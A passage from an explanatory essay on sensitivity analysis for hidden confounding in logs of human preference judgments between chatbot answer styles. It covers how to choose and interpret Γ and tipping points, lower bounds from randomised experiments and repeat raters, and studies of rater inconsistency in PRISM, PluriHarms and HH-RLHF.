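where U is the strength of the unmeasured confounding, M is the strength of the measured confounding, and k is the number the analyst has to choose. (They write Γ for k.) In one version, M is the logarithm of the largest odds ratio between two people who differ in only one recorded trait. For the company, this is the ratio between paying and free users of the same device, 2.7. Two raters with the same record but different professions have an odds ratio of 16. Since log 16 is 2.8 times log 2.7, the correct k is 2.8. An analyst who allowed the hidden trait to be twice as strong as payment would permit an odds ratio of only 2.7², or about 7.3.

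"Twice as strong as payment" is easier to discuss than a bare Γ, but the meaning of k depends on which recorded traits the analyst uses. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could abuse this choice. In the table, a conclusion that fails at an odds ratio of 3 could withstand a hidden trait twice as strong as device, but only one about 1.1 times as strong as payment. An author who wanted the conclusion to look robust could report only the comparison with device.

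Dropping traits one at a time can also make measured confounding look too weak. If the log recorded both a rater's payment status and monthly fee, dropping either would change nothing, because the other contains the same information. McClean and colleagues suggest dropping related traits as a group. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) also describes averaging the results over groups of a given size.

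Benchmarks have sampling error too. With the 500 computer users in the table, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.7 runs from about 1.9 to 3.9. Analysts seldom allow for this error, but McClean and colleagues include it in their confidence intervals. They find that it can make a conclusion look more or less robust, because errors in the benchmark can offset errors in the estimated effect or add to them.

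A benchmark can also overstate confounding, since a trait may strongly influence what people see but hardly affect their judgments. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) estimates both influences for each recorded trait and finds that few traits have a strong link to both the treatment and the outcome. For one outcome, total device usage scored 0.023 for its link to the outcome and 0.013 for its link to the treatment. None of the seven traits with the next strongest links to the outcome scored above 0.0012 for the treatment. An analyst who combined one trait's strong link to the outcome with another's strong link to the treatment could be guarding against a confounder unlike any trait in the data.

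### What a tipping point leaves open

Reporting a tipping point avoids choosing Γ, but readers still have to judge whether the tipping point is large. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) divides it by the strength of a recorded trait. If the ratio is above 1, only a hidden confounder stronger than that trait could overturn the result.

With payment and device recorded, the conclusion that technical answers beat the reference fails at about Γ = 4.1, well above the benchmarks of 1.67 and 2.13. The conclusion that technical answers beat plain ones fails at about Γ = 1.01. Even a hidden trait much weaker than device could reverse that ranking, so the analyst can dismiss it without knowing how the router works.

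High tipping points are harder to interpret because confounding can produce them. If the router had sent technical answers to 95% of experts and 5% of lay raters, those answers would have won 87% of their judgments, and the tipping point against the reference would have risen from 3.5 to 6.7. The true value would still be 0.60. A reader who took 6.7 as a sign of safety would be more confident in the more heavily confounded log.

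### Ruling out small values with randomised judgments

A randomised experiment can put a lower limit on Γ. In the company's coin-toss experiment, technical answers won 60% of the time, compared with 78% in the original log. By the formula for the sharp range, a confounder would need a strength of at least Γ = 2.64 to produce both figures. The same calculation for plain answers, with win rates of 70% and 76%, gives only 1.5, so the lower limit is 2.64.

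With 500 judgments of technical answers in each dataset, sampling error lowers this limit. If the true win rates were at the nearest ends of the two 95% intervals, Γ would need to be only about 1.8. That still rules out an analysis that assumes no confounding or sets Γ to 1.5.

Comparing the log with the experiment sets no upper limit on the strength of confounding, and the router's real strength was 4. Confounding can also be strong without showing up in the averages. If the log overstated the win rate of technical answers by 18 points on half the prompts and understated it by 18 points on the other half, the overall win rate would match the experiment. Comparing the two datasets by topic would reveal the problem, but each topic would have fewer judgments.

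The raters in the experiment and the log also have to come from the same population, or the gap between the win rates will reflect differences in people as well as confounding. The hormone-therapy studies described earlier have this problem, since few younger women joined the trial. Kallus and Zhou mention another example of confounding, in which search data suggested that eBay's search advertisements were effective. A randomised trial showed that much of the apparent effect was spurious, because the data did not record people's intentions or their loyalty to the site.

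A company that has randomised its two styles no longer needs sensitivity bounds to compare them. The lower limit on Γ is more useful for other logs from the same router, such as logs that include a third style the experiment left out. This use assumes that the router treats the new style much as it treated the old ones.

### Evidence that raters' traits and states affect judgments

Without an experiment, an analyst might look to studies of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reviews research showing that annotators' identities and beliefs influence how they label toxic language. Other studies it covers find that language datasets and models agree more with people who are Western, white, younger and university-educated. The Arena simulations described earlier suggest that personal tastes matter for chatbot answers too.

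Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM, where people score responses on a 100-point scale. They compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical prompts and responses, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is unclear how common such inconsistencies are, because they report 136 in 683 pairs (20%) in their main results but 24,138 in 43,933 (55%) in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold.

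Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. They scored each rater's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

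This figure is the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract describes it as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves carry equal weight, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine the two, since their sum, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, keeping only the consistent raters flipped the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

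The measure of inconsistency may also label careful raters as inconsistent when they distinguish mild requests from serious ones, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Still, the 13-point gap suggests that dropping the raters it labels inconsistent would shift the verdicts in one direction, not just remove random noise.

Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency in either dataset. A company therefore couldn't adjust for it by collecting demographic data. (This finding is about how steady people's ratings are, and people of different backgrounds may still prefer different answers.)

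Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and explained each decision. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not detect the swap in 91% of these 200 trials (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

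The result casts doubt on raters' explanations more than on their original choices. A person can choose a better answer for a good reason and forget the details a moment later. Participants never repeated a comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how often their choices would change.

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses required reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of unreliable feedback.

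Random errors like these are not confounding, however. Suppose a fifth of raters in a randomised experiment ignored the answers and tossed a coin. The win rate of technical answers would fall from 0.60 to 0.58 and that of plain answers from 0.70 to 0.66. Both would move towards one half, but plain answers would still have the higher win rate.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of judgments came from strained raters and strain raised the chance of preferring such a response by 15 percentage points, the overall win rate for such responses would be 3 points too high, however many raters took part.

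These figures are illustrations, and the authors have not measured the effect. They offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style work on public models, but not whether strain caused that style. Their evidence that annotators experience strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers have reported repeated exposure to violent material and little support. Testing directly whether longer exposure changes preferences would require companies' private records of individual raters.

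Even if the hypothesis is correct, strain isn't necessarily a confounder. If all the raters were equally strained and saw randomly chosen responses, we could correctly estimate from the log what strained people prefer. The estimate would be wrong for rested customers because they are a different target population, and no limit on Γ would correct that.

### Evidence about which responses raters see

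Studies showing that experts and lay raters disagree about technical answers establish only one of the two conditions for confounding, a gap between the two groups' win rates. The bias also depends on how unevenly the router showed those answers to the two groups.

The PluriHarms results show how much the bias depends on which raters see which prompts. If consistent raters made up 60% of the people who rated a particular prompt instead of 50%, the 13.2-point gap between the groups would make its mean rating too high by 0.1 × 13.2, or 1.3 points. The actual test of similar prompts has 673 observations from 100 people on seven pairs, an average of 96 people per pair. Because almost everyone rated the same prompts, differences between raters had little chance to bias comparisons between those prompts. This kind of design is good for studying disagreement, but it can't show how strongly a commercial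 router matches people to answers.

To measure how strong the confounding is, an analyst needs assignment data, such as the probability of each response when it was sampled, the sampler version, and the reason for any routing. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater codes, but they usually lack raters' previous exposure and detailed records of how tasks were allocated.

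If each rater appears several times, rater codes alone can be used to calculate a lower bound on Γ. In the company's log, a rater who has just seen a technical answer gets another one 68% of the time, and a rater who has seen three in a row gets a fourth 79% of the time. Since 79% is an average, some raters must have at least that chance of seeing a technical answer. Their odds are at least 3.8, compared with nominal odds of 1, so Γ must be at least 3.8. This bound is close to the true value of 4, and calculating it requires no experiment or record of anyone's profession.

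The calculation detects only traits that persist from one judgment to the next. The analyst has to compare people with similar prompts, because someone who keeps asking programming questions may keep getting technical answers for that reason alone. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the traits it detects affect people's judgments. A router that used one style more often in certain time zones would produce the same pattern, but would cause no bias if people in every time zone had the same tastes.

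In the public log of Arena votes, researchers could use the voter codes to check whether a person's earlier votes predict which models they see next, after allowing for the date. They should find no link if Arena followed its published sampling rule. In HH-RLHF, they can only check whether the mix of models differed between batches or between the two kinds of task. PRISM links scores to raters' backgrounds, so researchers can estimate how much background affects scores. They can't use any of these datasets to measure the effect of a passing mood or a job that nobody recorded.

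### Is a bound with a debatable Γ worth reporting?

A single estimate depends on a value of Γ, just as a range does. Reporting 0.78 for technical answers assumes Γ = 1, meaning no unrecorded confounding, which is hard to defend for a system that personalises its answers. Manski's criticism of "incredible certitude" therefore applies more to the single estimate than to a graph of the range against Γ. The graph lets readers judge which values of Γ are plausible and revise that judgment when someone publishes the routing rules.

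A bound can give false reassurance. Many readers would take the payment benchmark's range of 0.67 to 0.81 for a kind of confidence interval, but it excludes the true value. A policy trained with too small a Γ also loses its improvement guarantee. An author can even choose Γ after seeing which value supports the preferred conclusion. Fixing Γ in advance and giving the reason for the choice would prevent that, but wouldn't make the value correct.

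The objections are much weaker when the tipping point is low. In the company's original log, the lead of technical answers over plain ones disappears at Γ = 1.09, so we can tell that the log doesn't support the ranking without knowing the router's exact strength. Reporting this could have stopped the company from choosing the worse style. The tipping point of 3.5 against the reference deserves less trust by itself, because whether 3.5 is high depends on how the company paired raters with answers. For that comparison, the company should publish its assignment data with the bound, or at least the evidence it used to choose Γ.
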